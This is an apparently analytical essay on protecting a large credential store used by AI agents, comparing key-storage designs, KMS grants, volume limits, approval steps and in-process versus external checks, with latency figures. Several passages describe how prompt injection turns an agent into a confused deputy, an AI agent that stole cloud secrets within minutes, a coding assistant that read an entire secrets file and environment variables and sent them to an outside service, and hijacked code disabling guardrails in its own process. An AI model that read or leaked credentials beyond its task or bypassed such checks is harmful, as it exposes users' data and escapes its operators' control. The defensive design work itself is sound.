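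The gateway has to handle the credential for each live request, so none of the designs hides that credential from it. The designs differ in how well they protect the rest of the store if the controller (called the "broker" below) is compromised.

### The master key in the broker's memory

By default, agentgateway keeps the master key in a Secret, a record that the container system Kubernetes uses for sensitive settings. The broker reads the key once at start-up and uses it to decrypt data keys in its own memory.

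An attacker who takes over this broker can copy the key and the database, then decrypt all 100,000 credentials offline without leaving a record. An ordinary computer could probably unwrap that many data keys in under a second. The stolen key also decrypts credentials stored after the theft, if the attacker gets a newer copy of the database before the owner replaces the key.

A cluster administrator or anyone with a backup of the cluster's database can read the Secret, so the attacker may not need to break into the broker. Posta advises against using this design in production. n8n's main process is similarly exposed, since it loads its key from a file or an environment variable.

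### A key service that the broker may call freely

In the next design, the master key stays inside AWS KMS, Amazon's key service. To read a credential, the broker sends KMS the wrapped data key and gets back the plain one. The broker's cloud identity has standing permission to make these requests. Each request carries an encryption context, a set of labels that includes the record's owner and the service's address. KMS checks the labels and writes them to CloudTrail, Amazon's audit log.

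A compromised broker has no master key to steal, but it can request one decryption after another until it has read the whole store. At an assumed 1,000 decryptions a second, that would take 100 seconds. The default limits in AWS's *Request quotas* are mostly much higher:

| Where the master key is | Decryptions per second | Shortest time for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most AWS regions | 10,000 | 10 seconds |
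| Six regions, including Ohio, Frankfurt and Tokyo | 20,000 | 5 seconds |
| Northern Virginia, Oregon and Ireland | 100,000 | 1 second |
| A CloudHSM or external key store | 1,800 | 56 seconds |

The highest quota was 50,000 requests a second until July 2024, when AWS (2024) doubled it. A real attack would probably take longer than these times, because everything in the company's account in that region shares the quota and the attacker would need many requests in progress at once. If each request took 10 milliseconds, the attacker would have to keep 1,000 open to reach 100,000 a second.

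Even so, the attacker could finish before anyone noticed. AWS totals KMS usage once a minute, so a ten-second burst might be over before it appeared on a graph. Posta suggests adding decoy records, which no legitimate task would decrypt. With 99 decoys scattered at random among the 100,000 credentials, an attacker decrypting 10,000 a second would hit the first decoy after about 1,000 decryptions on average, or a tenth of a second. The alarm triggered by the decoy would have to cut off the broker automatically, because a person could not respond in time.

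A lower quota would make alarms more useful. AWS lets customers ask for a decrease, and it counts each call against the account that makes it, even when another account owns the key. A company could therefore give the broker its own AWS account and ask for a limit just above the broker's normal traffic. If AWS agreed to a limit of 100 decryptions a second, a full read would take almost 17 minutes.

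The key service also makes recovery easier. If the owner withdraws the broker's permission after 12,000 decryptions, the other 88,000 records stay encrypted, and the owner can use CloudTrail to see which credentials to revoke. If the attacker decrypts all 100,000 records first, the owner has to revoke every credential, just as if the master key had leaked. But the attacker can't read credentials added later, because those have new data keys.

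Posta considers this a reasonable place to stop if you only need to be able to detect and revoke access. That seems right for a store with a few hundred of one company's own credentials. But detection and revocation are weak protection for 100,000 customers' credentials when the quotas allow someone to read them all in seconds.

### Why the key service can't check the user

KMS can't check whether each decryption is for the right user, because it authenticates the broker, whose identity is the same whichever user it is serving. A key policy can require a label to have a fixed value, but it can't require the owner label to match the user behind the current request, because KMS never receives that user's login. A compromised broker can therefore supply the correct labels for every record.

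Other secret stores can take the user's permissions into account. HashiCorp's *Secure agent permissions with Vault* describes an agent that logs in with a token listing what the current session may access. Vault Enterprise, the company's secret store, allows only what the user's permissions, the agent's maximum permissions and the session's token all permit. If a broker had to present such a token for each request, a hijacked broker could access only what the tokens it had received allowed. Posta's objection to Vault applies to the more common arrangement, in which the broker logs in as itself and can read every secret in its part of the store.

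A company can also give each customer a separate master key. AWS describes a central service that manages such keys and lets other services use them through delegated roles. Separate keys limit the damage only if a broker can't take on every customer's role on demand.

### Decryption only with a grant

In Posta's third design, the broker keeps the encrypted records but loses its standing permission to decrypt. For each decryption it needs a grant, a temporary KMS permission that lets one identity use a key for specified operations. Only the grant issuer can create one. When Alice's agent needs her GitHub token, the components work in this order:

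1. The gateway receives the agent's request along with a login token that identifies Alice. It signs a proof that the request is live. The proof names the service, includes a hash of Alice's identifier, expires after about 30 seconds and works only once.
2. The broker receives the login token and the proof from the gateway, finds Alice's encrypted record and asks the grant issuer for permission to unwrap its data key.
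3. The grant issuer verifies Alice's login token using the company's login provider, checks the gateway's proof and applies the operator's policy.
4. The grant issuer works out Alice's owner label itself and creates a grant for records with that label and GitHub's address.
5. The broker sends KMS the wrapped data key, its labels and a grant token. KMS returns the data key.
6. The broker decrypts the GitHub token and passes it to the gateway. The grant issuer then retires the grant.

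The broker needs the grant token to use a new grant immediately, because new grants don't take effect everywhere at once. According to the blog Barking Iguana, AWS says the delay is usually less than a few seconds but can be several minutes.

#### How the encryption context ties a grant to Alice

The owner label is o = HMAC(k, s), a keyed hash of the user's identifier s with key k. When the broker first wraps Alice's data key, KMS binds her labels to the ciphertext. The wrapped key is w = Enc(M, d; C), where M is the master key, d is her data key and C is the full set of labels.

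A grant carries its own set of labels, G. Before KMS decrypts w for a broker that relies on a grant, the request has to pass two checks:

- the labels in the request must include every label in G;
- the labels in the request must be exactly the labels C that KMS bound to w.

Suppose a hijacked broker has a grant for Alice and tries to use it to unwrap Bob's data key. The grant applies only if the labels in the request include Alice's owner label, and decryption works only if those labels match the ones bound to Bob's ciphertext. Bob's labels don't include Alice's owner label, so the request fails whichever labels the broker sends.

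AWS similarly uses grants to control how its own database service decrypts customers' storage. The method works only with symmetric encryption keys, because other kinds of KMS key don't accept an encryption context.

#### What a compromised broker can still read

A hijacked broker can read a credential only if the gateway has signed a live request for it. Any user login tokens the broker has collected aren't enough, because it can't forge the gateway's signature. In the running example, it could read at most 200 credentials during one task.

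Posta's conclusion that a compromised broker "can't mass decrypt, period" holds for a quick theft but less so for an attacker who stays. If users' tasks use 5,000 different credentials in a day, the attacker can collect 5% of the store that day. Over several months, the attacker might collect most of the credentials that people regularly use, though those that nobody uses stay safe. The broker also encrypts each new or refreshed credential, so the attacker sees those in plain text as they arrive.

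An attacker who also takes over the gateway can sign false proofs. They could then read the credentials of any user whose login token had reached the two programs and hadn't expired.

#### What happens if the grant issuer falls too

The grant issuer has no database, no wrapped keys and no permission to decrypt, so an attacker who takes over only the grant issuer learns nothing from the store. This protection depends on a policy that restricts which grants the issuer can create. According to AWS, an identity allowed to create grants doesn't need to have the permissions it grants. Without further restrictions, an attacker could have the grant issuer authorise an outside account, then use that account to decrypt the wrapped keys in a stolen copy of the database. Posta's policy prevents this by requiring that every grant go to the broker, allow only decryption and include a restriction on labels.

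An attacker who compromises both components can create grants for any user, which leaves the store about as exposed as when the broker could call KMS freely. By default, AWS allows 50 new grants a second, so creating one for each of the 100,000 records would take about 33 minutes.

The attacker may not need that many grants. Posta's policy requires each grant to restrict labels but doesn't fix their values. A hijacked grant issuer could probably create a grant that mentions only GitHub's address, which would cover every user's GitHub record. If the credentials belonged to 20 services, 20 grants would cover the whole store. Operators should therefore check whether their policy can require an owner label in every grant.

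The two components should also have different administrators where possible. Posta runs them as separate deployments with separate cloud identities, but if they share a Kubernetes cluster, someone who takes control of the cluster can probably take over both.

### Where per-request grants stop scaling

The limit of 50 grants a second also restricts honest traffic. If each of a task's 200 calls needs its own grant, a company can start only 15 tasks a minute. A decryption quota of 10,000 a second, the default in most AWS regions, would allow 3,000 tasks a minute. The grant issuer also has to retire grants, and AWS limits it to retiring 50 a second. AWS Fundamentals' *AWS KMS Service Limits* puts the maximum at 50,000 grants per key, so if retirement failed at full load, the key would reach its limit in about 17 minutes.

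Posta devotes a follow-up article, *Where KMS Grants Stop Scaling*, to this problem and prefers a variant of the design. AWS also raises these quotas on request.

Another option is to issue one grant per credential for a whole task. If the 200 calls use five credentials, the company can start 600 tasks a minute. For any single record, this weakens security only slightly, since a broker that has unwrapped a data key can keep it anyway. The risk comes from the number of grants open at once. With ten-minute tasks at full load, there would be 30,000, and an attacker who broke in could use them all immediately. With 30-second grants, there would be 1,500.

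### What "the key never leaves" promises

Managed key services generally keep master keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), devices that perform encryption internally and are built to resist key extraction. AWS lets customers who want to control the module keep a KMS key in their own CloudHSM cluster or in an external key store outside AWS. Both options have a fixed limit of 1,800 operations a second, so reading the whole store would take at least 56 seconds instead of ten or fewer. The extra time comes from the quota, not from how well the hardware protects the key.

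If a master key never leaves its module, an attacker who controls the broker can't copy it. Every unwrapping has to go through the module, where the owner can record it and withdraw permission. After removing the attacker, the owner doesn't have to worry that someone still has a copy of the master key.

But a module can't tell a hijacked broker from a healthy one with the same identity. It also has to release the data keys, since the broker needs them to decrypt records. An attacker who collects all 100,000 data keys can read the entire store offline, even though the master key never left the hardware.

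KMS accepts keys that a customer generated outside it, and the original key may still be in a file or a backup. A company that needs the full benefit should generate the master key inside the module.

Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's equivalent service, stores both "keys", which it uses on a caller's behalf, and "secrets", which it returns to authorised callers. If a developer saves a master key as a secret, the broker has to download it to use it, which puts the key back in the broker's memory.

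Administrators are another weak point because anyone who can change a key's permissions can authorise a new caller. Microsoft (2026) described an attack on a company's cloud systems that began with a compromised identity. According to VPNCentral's *Storm-2949 abused Microsoft Entra ID accounts to steal Microsoft 365 and Azure*, the attackers changed the access settings of Azure Key Vault and read dozens of secrets within four minutes. Some of those secrets helped them get into the production application they were targeting. The broker's identity should therefore not be allowed to change the master key's permissions.

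### The identity that lets the broker in

The broker has to authenticate to a key service before using it. If it does so with a password in a configuration file, that password becomes the starting secret, and anyone who copies it can make the same requests as the broker.

The Azure Key Vault intrusion that Microsoft disclosed on 5 November 2026 shows how quickly an attacker can exploit such a leak. An AI agent found an application's login on GitHub and was taking data from the vault five minutes after it began searching. When a batch of its requests to the vault failed because they used the wrong API version, the agent corrected them without human help in about 28 seconds, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke*.

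Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos en cinco* (2026) stresses that five minutes was one observed case, not an average. Help Net Security links the intrusion to ARTEX, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed it to AI agents in general. None of these reports says the agent obtained a master encryption key. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) says intruders in related attacks took Key Vault secrets, storage keys and API keys for AI services.

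One login was enough in that case because the vault held the data the agent wanted. With envelope encryption, a thief with the broker's login also needs the wrapped data keys from the database. In Posta's grant design, even the login and a copy of the database aren't enough, because the broker's identity can't decrypt anything without a grant.

Alarms may not stop an intruder who has a valid login. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework to their* (2026) reports that ARTEX's rapid and varied requests stand out in logs. But a successful sign-in looks like normal application activity, and five minutes leaves little time to investigate, so it is safer to have no reusable login that could leak.

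#### Replacing the stored secret

Microsoft recommends managed identities, where the cloud platform confirms a program's identity without the developer storing a password. The program usually gets a short-lived credential from a local address on its machine or container. Posta recommends the AWS equivalents for production.

This removes the secret from source code, but malicious software on the broker's machine can still reach it. Microsoft analysed malware, distributed through a JavaScript package, that requested cloud credentials from those local addresses and then tried to list the secrets in AWS's secret store across more than 16 regions. It also looked for Vault login tokens in environment variables. An agent on the same machine as the broker could request the broker's identity in the same way and bypass the broker, so the operator has to block the agent's access to those addresses.

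Programs outside the cloud platform can use workload identity federation. *Decouple Agent Auth From Your MCP Server* (Twist, 2026) describes a gateway that exchanges a signed identity token, issued by a provider that Google Cloud trusts, for a short-lived Google token. Twist says the gateway "holds no keys to leak". But the provider still has a signing key, and anyone who stole it could impersonate the gateway. Federation moves the starting secret to an organisation that may be better at protecting it.

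Posta's grant issuer needs a user's current login token, which may not exist when an agent works overnight. Auth0's *Token Vault Privileged Worker*, an early-access service for such agents, identifies the worker by a private key or certificate instead of a shared password. Each worker login covers at most five connections to outside services and 20 permissions. The operator can also restrict the login to certain network addresses, which blocks a thief working from elsewhere but not one who has taken over the worker's machine.

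Auth0 says these limits keep a leaked login from exposing every user's data. But the limits apply to services and permissions, and Auth0 mentions none on users. Someone with a stolen worker login might therefore still collect one service's tokens for a great many users, unless the operator adds such a limit.

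## Limit what the agent can do with keys it cannot read

An agent that can't copy the master key can still ask the broker to use it. If the broker carries out every well-formed request, an attacker who has hijacked the agent may not need to steal any keys.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler there and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files there. The billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output replaced the billing records.

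The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, and no way to specify which one to use. The code that wrote the debugging file had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission.

Hardy's solution is a capability, a single object that identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user without a capability for the billing file couldn't give the compiler one.

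A broker is in much the same position as the compiler, because it can decrypt every record in the store and the agent tells it which one to use. In his interview with Help Net Security, Thakker describes a proxy that adds credentials to any request as "a confused deputy waiting for instructions." CapSeal's handles are capabilities in Hardy's sense, so an agent can use only the ones the policy engine has granted.

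But capabilities don't fully solve prompt injection. To do its work, Alice's agent needs a capability for her mailbox. If instructions in a stranger's email take over the agent, the agent becomes the confused deputy and presents a valid capability on the stranger's behalf, so the broker also has to limit how much damage a valid request can do.

### Copying a store through permitted requests

Suppose the broker runs on its own host, the master key never leaves its hardware module, and nobody breaks into either. The broker returns one credential per request and checks only that the caller is a registered agent. A hijacked agent could request the records one by one and, at ten requests a second, collect all 100,000 credentials in plain text in just under three hours. A legitimate task makes only 200 calls, but this design doesn't cap calls at that number.

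A broker that adds credentials to outgoing requests wouldn't reveal them to the agent. But the agent could still send repeated requests through the broker to collect the data those credentials give access to, such as every customer's email.

In the Azure Key Vault intrusion, too, the attacker's agent used the vault's normal interface. Help Net Security adds that the FBI later warned of related intrusions that went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, so limits need to take effect automatically.

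### How much isolation helps

Kenney and colleagues rated eight threats to API credentials, first without and then with a vault separating the credentials from the agent. Each rating is likelihood multiplied by impact, both scored from 1 to 5, so the highest rating is 25.

| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Over-privileged connection | 20 | 15 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Replay of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
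| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connection | 9 | 6 |
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Discovery of credentials at run time | 20 | 4 |
| Credential sent to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |

The vault helps most with threats that depend on finding or copying a credential. It barely reduces the danger of an over-privileged connection, because an agent can still delete a project if the token in the vault allows it. Prompt injection also remains a serious threat, because an attacker doesn't need to see a secret to change the agent's actions.

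The researchers were rating their own company's product. Their ratings are "ordinal expert judgments", so a fall from 25 to 12 doesn't mean the risk has halved. Their 16 probes tested where credentials were visible and where they were sent, but none included an injection attempt. Kenney and colleagues say that running an established injection benchmark would be the most valuable next step.

The order of the ratings is believable because it follows from what a vault does. The size of the drop for prompt injection is more doubtful, because an attacker who wants to read Alice's mailbox can do so just as well when the token is in a vault.

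### Identities and permissions

If every agent uses the same login, the broker can't give them different rights, and no one can tell from the logs which one was hijacked. Thakker would give every agent its own identity. An agent that works for one person should also carry that person's identity and be able to do only what both the agent and the person are allowed to do.

The most direct remedy for the confused deputy is to limit the agent to the credentials of the user it is working for. If Alice has eight of the 100,000 credentials in the store, the broker can refuse an agent working for her access to the rest. The broker must get the user's identity from the company's login system, since a hijacked agent could claim to be working for anyone.

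An agent that sorts support tickets for the whole business has no single user to restrict it. Thakker would let it read the ticket queue but change only labels and routing.

Separate identities also make it easier to shut down one agent. To do so, an operator has to stop the agent's task and revoke its credentials. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that stopping a task may leave its tokens valid at other services, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

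Narrow permissions at the outside service reduce the danger of an over-privileged connection. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate identities for reading and writing, and individual users' logins instead of shared administrator tokens. In OpenAI's example, a coding agent has to fix a bug, but the repository contains instructions to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. The agent can propose these changes but has no permission to merge them. The repository enforces this rule, so it still applies if the broker has a bug.

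Permissions can't always express what the task allows. OpenAI also describes an invoice agent that notices a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, but nobody authorised the agent to make a new legal commitment.

### Destination lists

A list of allowed destinations limits where a hijacked agent can send what it has read. Thakker would start with no network access and add exact hosts as the agent needs them. He is most concerned about agents that can access private data, read content from strangers and send data out, because a single email containing malicious instructions can make them leak that data.

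Package installation often weakens these lists, because operators approve public package registries that anyone can publish to. Thakker recommends an internal registry instead.

Even an approved host can receive stolen data. The agent can put a customer's record in the address of an ordinary web request, or post it to the attacker's project on GitHub. Path limits like CapSeal's block some of these requests, but checking a request's destination doesn't reveal whether its contents are confidential.

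### A volume limit in the running example

Suppose one hijacked agent can ask for any of the 100,000 credentials in the store and starts a new task every ten minutes. Legitimate tasks make 200 calls but use only about five different credentials. The time the agent needs to copy the store depends heavily on whether the broker counts calls or different credentials.

| Limit | Most credentials in a day | Time to copy the store |
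|---|---|---|
| None, at ten requests a second | All 100,000 | Just under 3 hours |
| 200 calls per task | 28,800 | 3.5 days |
| 10 different credentials per task | 1,440 | 69 days |
| 10 per task and 100 per agent per day | 100 | 1,000 days |

Limiting how many different credentials an agent can use per task works much better than limiting its calls, because an honest agent calls the same few services repeatedly. A limit of ten credentials allows for an unusual task, but a hijacked agent can take only 0.01% of the store before the task ends. The broker has to keep the count itself and use task identities that the agent can't create. Otherwise, the agent could reset its allowance by claiming to have started a new task.

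If the same poisoned web page hijacks 50 agents, together they can take 5,000 credentials a day and copy the store in 20 days. The broker therefore also needs a limit across all agents, or a rule that ties each request to one user.

A broker that makes the calls itself should also limit the amount of data returned, because one call to a sales database might return 10,000 customers' details.

No volume limit will stop a patient attacker who wants only a few records. Thakker suggests a security exercise in which a hijacked support agent sends out other customers' records a few at a time over a week. That traffic could stay below any reasonable limit.

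Spending caps work on the same principle. Thakker says that in the most expensive agent incident he had seen that year, agents on one engineer's account spent roughly $500,000 on cloud services in about 36 hours. If they spent at a steady rate, a $5,000 cap would have stopped them in the first hour.

### Human approval

Some actions are harmful even once, so a volume limit is not enough. Kenney and colleagues would require approval for money transfers, deletions, publication outside the company, changes to privileges, bulk exports, changes to production systems and expensive calls.

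A designer can decide where to require approval by identifying what OpenAI calls the "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome an agent can produce before it needs another independent decision. If that outcome is deleting a customer's account, the designer should add an approval step before deletion.

Approval often comes too late to protect confidential data. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customer records and drafts a reply. A person can stop the reply, but the agent has already read the records and may be able to disclose them another way. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) adds that an attacker can lead an agent to the approval step through a series of harmless-looking actions. The reviewer might then approve the last action without knowing what came before it.

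OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. The broker should write that description from the actual request, since a hijacked agent could supply a reassuring but false one. Only a small number of consequential actions should require approval, because people who see too many requests stop reading them.

### When another copy is within reach

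A broker can control only the requests that go through it. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes two incidents in which an agent had another route. NordLayer, a network security company, found both with its own monitoring product. Neither involved an attacker.

In one case, an engineer asked a coding assistant to review some software changes. The project's instructions were to get a GitLab token from a configuration file, which also contained production passwords and logins for an internal human resources system and a business intelligence service. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. When it later worked in a fresh copy of the project without that file, it read all of the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. It then recommended replacing the exposed credentials.

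The task needed one token. Even if a well-isolated broker had supplied it, the other passwords would still have been in the file and the environment.

In the other case, a company's connection between its AI assistant and Confluence, a documentation platform, appeared to block access to certain pages. An employee asked whether an API token would work instead, and it did. Cleaning up old files wouldn't have helped, because the employee could use a new credential. The company needed to enforce the restriction in Confluence itself, where it would apply to every connection.

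An approval step can also create copies of a secret. When a developer using Claude Code approves a command with "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saves the exact command in a settings file, including any password in it. According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*, the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of these files. Common secret scanners missed many of them because a password typed into a command may look like an ordinary word.

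After a company moves to a key service, an agent may still be able to read the old master key, perhaps in an environment variable or a deployment script. The company should re-encrypt the data keys under a new master key, then delete the old key and any database backups it can still decrypt. It should also replace any credentials it moves into a broker, so that forgotten copies stop working.

### The case for checks inside the agent's process

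Permissions and destination lists normally apply to each request separately. Kaptein and colleagues argue that this misses many violations, because the harm comes from the order of the actions. For example, an agent may be allowed to read customer records and to send email, but not to email anyone outside the company after reading those records.

They define a policy as a function π(A, P, s, Σ) that returns the probability that a proposed action would break a rule. A is the agent's identity, P is the list of steps it has taken, s is the proposed action, and Σ is a shared record of what the organisation's agents have done. Ordinary access control uses A and the type of action but ignores P.

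One of their policies scores an action above 0 only if the agent is about to send data outside and has already read sensitive data. The score is the highest sensitivity of the data read, divided by the maximum on the scale. If the maximum is 5, an email scores 0 when the agent has read only public pages with a sensitivity of 0, and 0.8 after it has read a record with a sensitivity of 4.

The system combines the scores from all its policies with the formula v = 1 − ∏(1 − πⱼ). If a second policy gave the email a score of 0.5 alongside the first policy's 0.8, the combined score would be 1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9. The system could then allow the email, pause for approval or end the task, depending on the organisation's thresholds. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, and they acknowledge that current scores indicate severity and haven't been calibrated as probabilities.

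Kyvvu, a Dutch company that Kaptein co-founded, sells software based on this approach. In IO+'s *'This action is fine, except after that one'* (2026), he describes a small library inside the agent's process that checks every action before it happens. The company says 99% of its checks finish within 296 microseconds. Kaptein objects that gateways between an agent and its model can inspect what the model proposes but not what the agent's program does. A credential broker handles the program's actual calls, but only those that need a credential. In the NordLayer case, a broker would not have detected the assistant reading a local file, but a check inside the process could have blocked the read.

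But hijacked code in the same process can disable the check. A script could replace it with a function that approves everything, or open its own network connection without calling it. Kaptein and colleagues write that an agent that can write code could bypass guardrails in its own process, and they call for enforcement outside the agent. The library Kaptein described seven months later fits poorly with that recommendation, though IO+ mentions that the software can also run as a sidecar.

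NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* takes the opposite position to Kyvvu, arguing that controls belong outside the agent's process because developers increasingly design the agent's own software to be modified and extended. NVIDIA also has a product to promote, a runtime called OpenShell that enforces policy from outside. But developers of in-process tools give similar warnings. Strands Agents' *Strands Shell Security Model* describes a layer that checks file, network and credential operations in the same process as the developer's code, and calls it "not a hardened sandbox."

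The better choice depends mostly on whether the agent can run arbitrary code. If it has only a fixed set of tools, injected text can influence which tools it calls but can't rewrite the process, so an in-process check is useful protection. If it can run code, the check still catches accidents but isn't reliable against an attacker.

A broker can enforce many rules about sequences of actions from outside the agent. Kaptein and colleagues point out that most policies need only a short summary of the task, such as the highest sensitivity of the data read, whether someone has approved the action and how many steps the agent has taken. The broker can keep that summary for the calls it makes. A check inside the agent can add reports of local file reads, which the broker should use only to tighten its limits. If a hijacked agent stops sending these reports, the broker's own limits still apply.

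## Count the cost in delay and in daily use

A broker adds a little time to every call. Its passphrases and approval prompts also take up people's time. This time is harder to measure and probably matters more, because someone who finds the broker a nuisance can go back to keeping credentials in a file.

### What the broker itself adds

Jin and colleagues sent the same web and SSH requests directly and through CapSeal. They ran 500 measured trials for each system and protocol, in ten rounds of 50, with five warm-up trials before each round. The target servers were local, and no language model was running.

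| Protocol | Direct, median | Through CapSeal, median | Added | Direct, 95th percentile | Through CapSeal, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP | 0.160 ms | 0.309 ms | 0.149 ms | 0.201 ms | 0.351 ms |
| SSH | 7.470 ms | 7.678 ms | 0.208 ms | 9.954 ms | 10.500 ms |

The HTTP time nearly doubles because a request to a local server takes almost no time without the broker. The broker does roughly the same work wherever the request goes. If GitHub took 100 milliseconds to answer, an extra 0.149 milliseconds would add about 0.15%. The SSH commands already took longer, so a similar delay added only 2.8%.

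The SSH trials reused a connection that was already logged in. Logging in again for every command would be much slower, whether a broker or an agent did it. Jin and colleagues don't say how much of the added time, if any, came from decrypting credentials. With the master key in the broker's memory, decryption would add very little, since an ordinary processor can unwrap a 32-byte key in microseconds at most.

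They also found CapSeal faster than two other systems that check agents' actions, but they tested their own versions of those systems, rebuilt from public descriptions. The slower of the two added 0.736 milliseconds to each HTTP request, or about 0.15 seconds over 200 requests, so speed is a poor reason to choose among the three.

### A delay budget for 200 calls

To judge these delays, a designer needs to know how long the task takes without them. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) measured coding tasks that took between 21.5 and 95.4 seconds, over 7 to 36.9 rounds of model and tool use. At roughly three seconds a round, a task with 200 rounds and one authenticated call in each would take about ten minutes.

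CapSeal's broker would add 200 × 0.149 milliseconds, or about 30 milliseconds. A remote key service adds much more. *Microbenchmarking Cloud Cryptographic Workloads for Privacy-Preserving Healthcare IoT* (Webb, Niure Kandel and colleagues, 2026) timed decryption with AWS KMS from small programs running in the same AWS region. Warm programs, meaning those already loaded, took a mean of 9.92 milliseconds in the fastest set-up and 32.10 in the cheapest. Cold starts took 22.81 and 48.50 milliseconds, respectively. These times cover the whole program, so the call to KMS was somewhat shorter. Each set-up ran only 30 times.

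With a grant issuer, each decryption must wait for a permission request and a new grant, but retiring the grant needn't delay the call. Posta acknowledges the extra latency but doesn't measure it. The table assumes that creating a grant takes as long as a decryption, and it leaves out the short trip between broker and issuer.

| Design | Added per call | Added per task | Share of ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
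| Local broker with the master key in memory | 0.15 ms | 0.03 s | 0.005% |
| Broker and a nearby key service | 10–32 ms | 2.0–6.4 s | 0.3–1.1% |
| Broker, nearby key service and grant issuer | 20–64 ms | 4.0–12.9 s | 0.7–2.1% |
| Broker and a distant key service, connection kept open | about 180 ms | 36 s | 6% |
| Broker and a distant key service, new connection each time | about 584 ms | 117 s | 19% |

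The last two rows use measurements from *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026), which tested a key server with a round-trip time of about 180 milliseconds. To decrypt a one-megabyte file, the system spent 584 milliseconds on the network and 0.60 milliseconds on the server's cryptography. Most of the network time probably went on setting up a new encrypted connection, which takes several round trips. To reduce delay, an operator should therefore put the key service near the broker and keep the connection open, since faster encryption would make almost no difference.

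The grant design is this fast only if the broker sends a grant token with each request. If the broker instead waited two seconds for each new grant to take effect, a ten-minute task would take almost seven minutes longer.

A remote proxy that adds the credential for the agent adds about as much delay as a nearby key service. Keymesh, which sells such a proxy, tested it on requests to an OpenAI model. The median time to the first part of a streamed answer rose from 378 to 427 milliseconds, and the median time to a complete answer rose from 783 to 792. The proxy should add about the same delay in both cases, so the difference between the two increases, 49 and 9 milliseconds, may just be noise from a test with ten runs. At these rates, 200 calls would take 1.8 to 9.8 seconds longer.

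Most users would struggle to notice delays of this size. *TraceLab* (2026) found that coding agents' tool calls took 16.8 seconds on average, mainly because a few were very slow. For Claude, 70% of calls finished within a second but made up less than 1% of total tool time, while calls longer than a minute made up 92%.

### What caching saves and what it exposes

The budget assumes a fresh decryption for every call, but a typical task in the running example uses only about five credentials. If the broker keeps each data key in memory after unwrapping it, the task needs five decryptions instead of 200. A nearby key service then adds at most 0.16 seconds, and the distant one with new connections adds about three seconds.

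Caching can also cut the key service's bill. AWS's *Caching KMS data keys in multi-thread environments* describes NICE Actimize, a financial crime detection company that encrypts millions of messages a day. Whenever a cached key expired, many threads requested a replacement from KMS at once. The company changed its cache so one thread made the request while the others waited, and its KMS costs fell by 77%. Part of that saving came from using one data key for many writes. A credential store should cache data keys only for reading, so each new credential gets its own key.

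The price is that plain data keys stay in the broker's memory, in this case for an hour by default. How much this matters depends on who can authorise a decryption:

- If the broker can call the key service freely, an attacker who takes it over can decrypt the whole store anyway, so the cache adds little risk.
- If the broker needs a grant for each decryption, the cache lets an attacker skip that check. Suppose users' tasks draw on 5,000 different credentials, spread evenly over a day. An hour-long cache would hold about 210 data keys when the attacker arrived, and a ten-minute cache about 35.

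Cached keys also keep working after the owner withdraws the broker's permission, and the key service's log no longer records each use. The broker should clear its cache on command and keep its own log. Some caches refresh an entry only when a program next requests it, which could leave an unused key in memory well past the hour, so the designer should also set a firm expiry time.

AWS recommends that most companies add a layer of "branch keys" between the master key and the data keys. The application holds a branch key in memory, and one branch key can wrap thousands or millions of data keys. This is efficient for messages but dangerous for this use, because an attacker who copied the branch key and the database could open every record protected by that key offline. The broker would again be holding something close to a master key. A separate branch key for each customer would limit the loss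 to the customers whose keys were in memory.

### Containers and virtual machines

Stronger boundaries add some delay while the agent runs and more when it starts. According to Maiti, gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer. Two hundred new connections would add at most a second. Sequential file reads are 20 to 40% slower, which Maiti considers unimportant for the company's agents. The slowdown might matter for a coding agent that builds large projects.

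Start-up can take far longer than anything in the budget. *AgentCgroup* (2026) studied 144 agent tasks in containers, with a median length of 8.1 minutes, and found that starting the container and the agent took 31 to 48% of the total time. For a task of median length, that is about 2.5 to 4 minutes. Isolation accounts for only part of this, since the agent software also has to start.

Starting a new sandbox for each script slows short scripts the most, proportionally. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and small virtual machines are too heavy for a Python script that runs for 50 milliseconds, and aims to start in under 10 milliseconds using Linux features that don't need root. But the script still shares the host's kernel.

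*Readie* (2026) keeps container-level isolation but starts each sandbox from a saved copy of memory with common libraries already loaded. In tests on 15,000 scripts, this reduced start-up time and total time. An operator should never save a broker this way after it has loaded the master key, because the saved file would contain the key.

The broker can run for weeks, so its start-up time hardly matters. A company that runs the broker on a separate host pays mainly for the extra machine and its upkeep.

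### Who unlocks the store after a restart

After a restart, a broker needs the master key or access to a service that holds it. If that requires a person to type a passphrase, agents can't work until that person is available.

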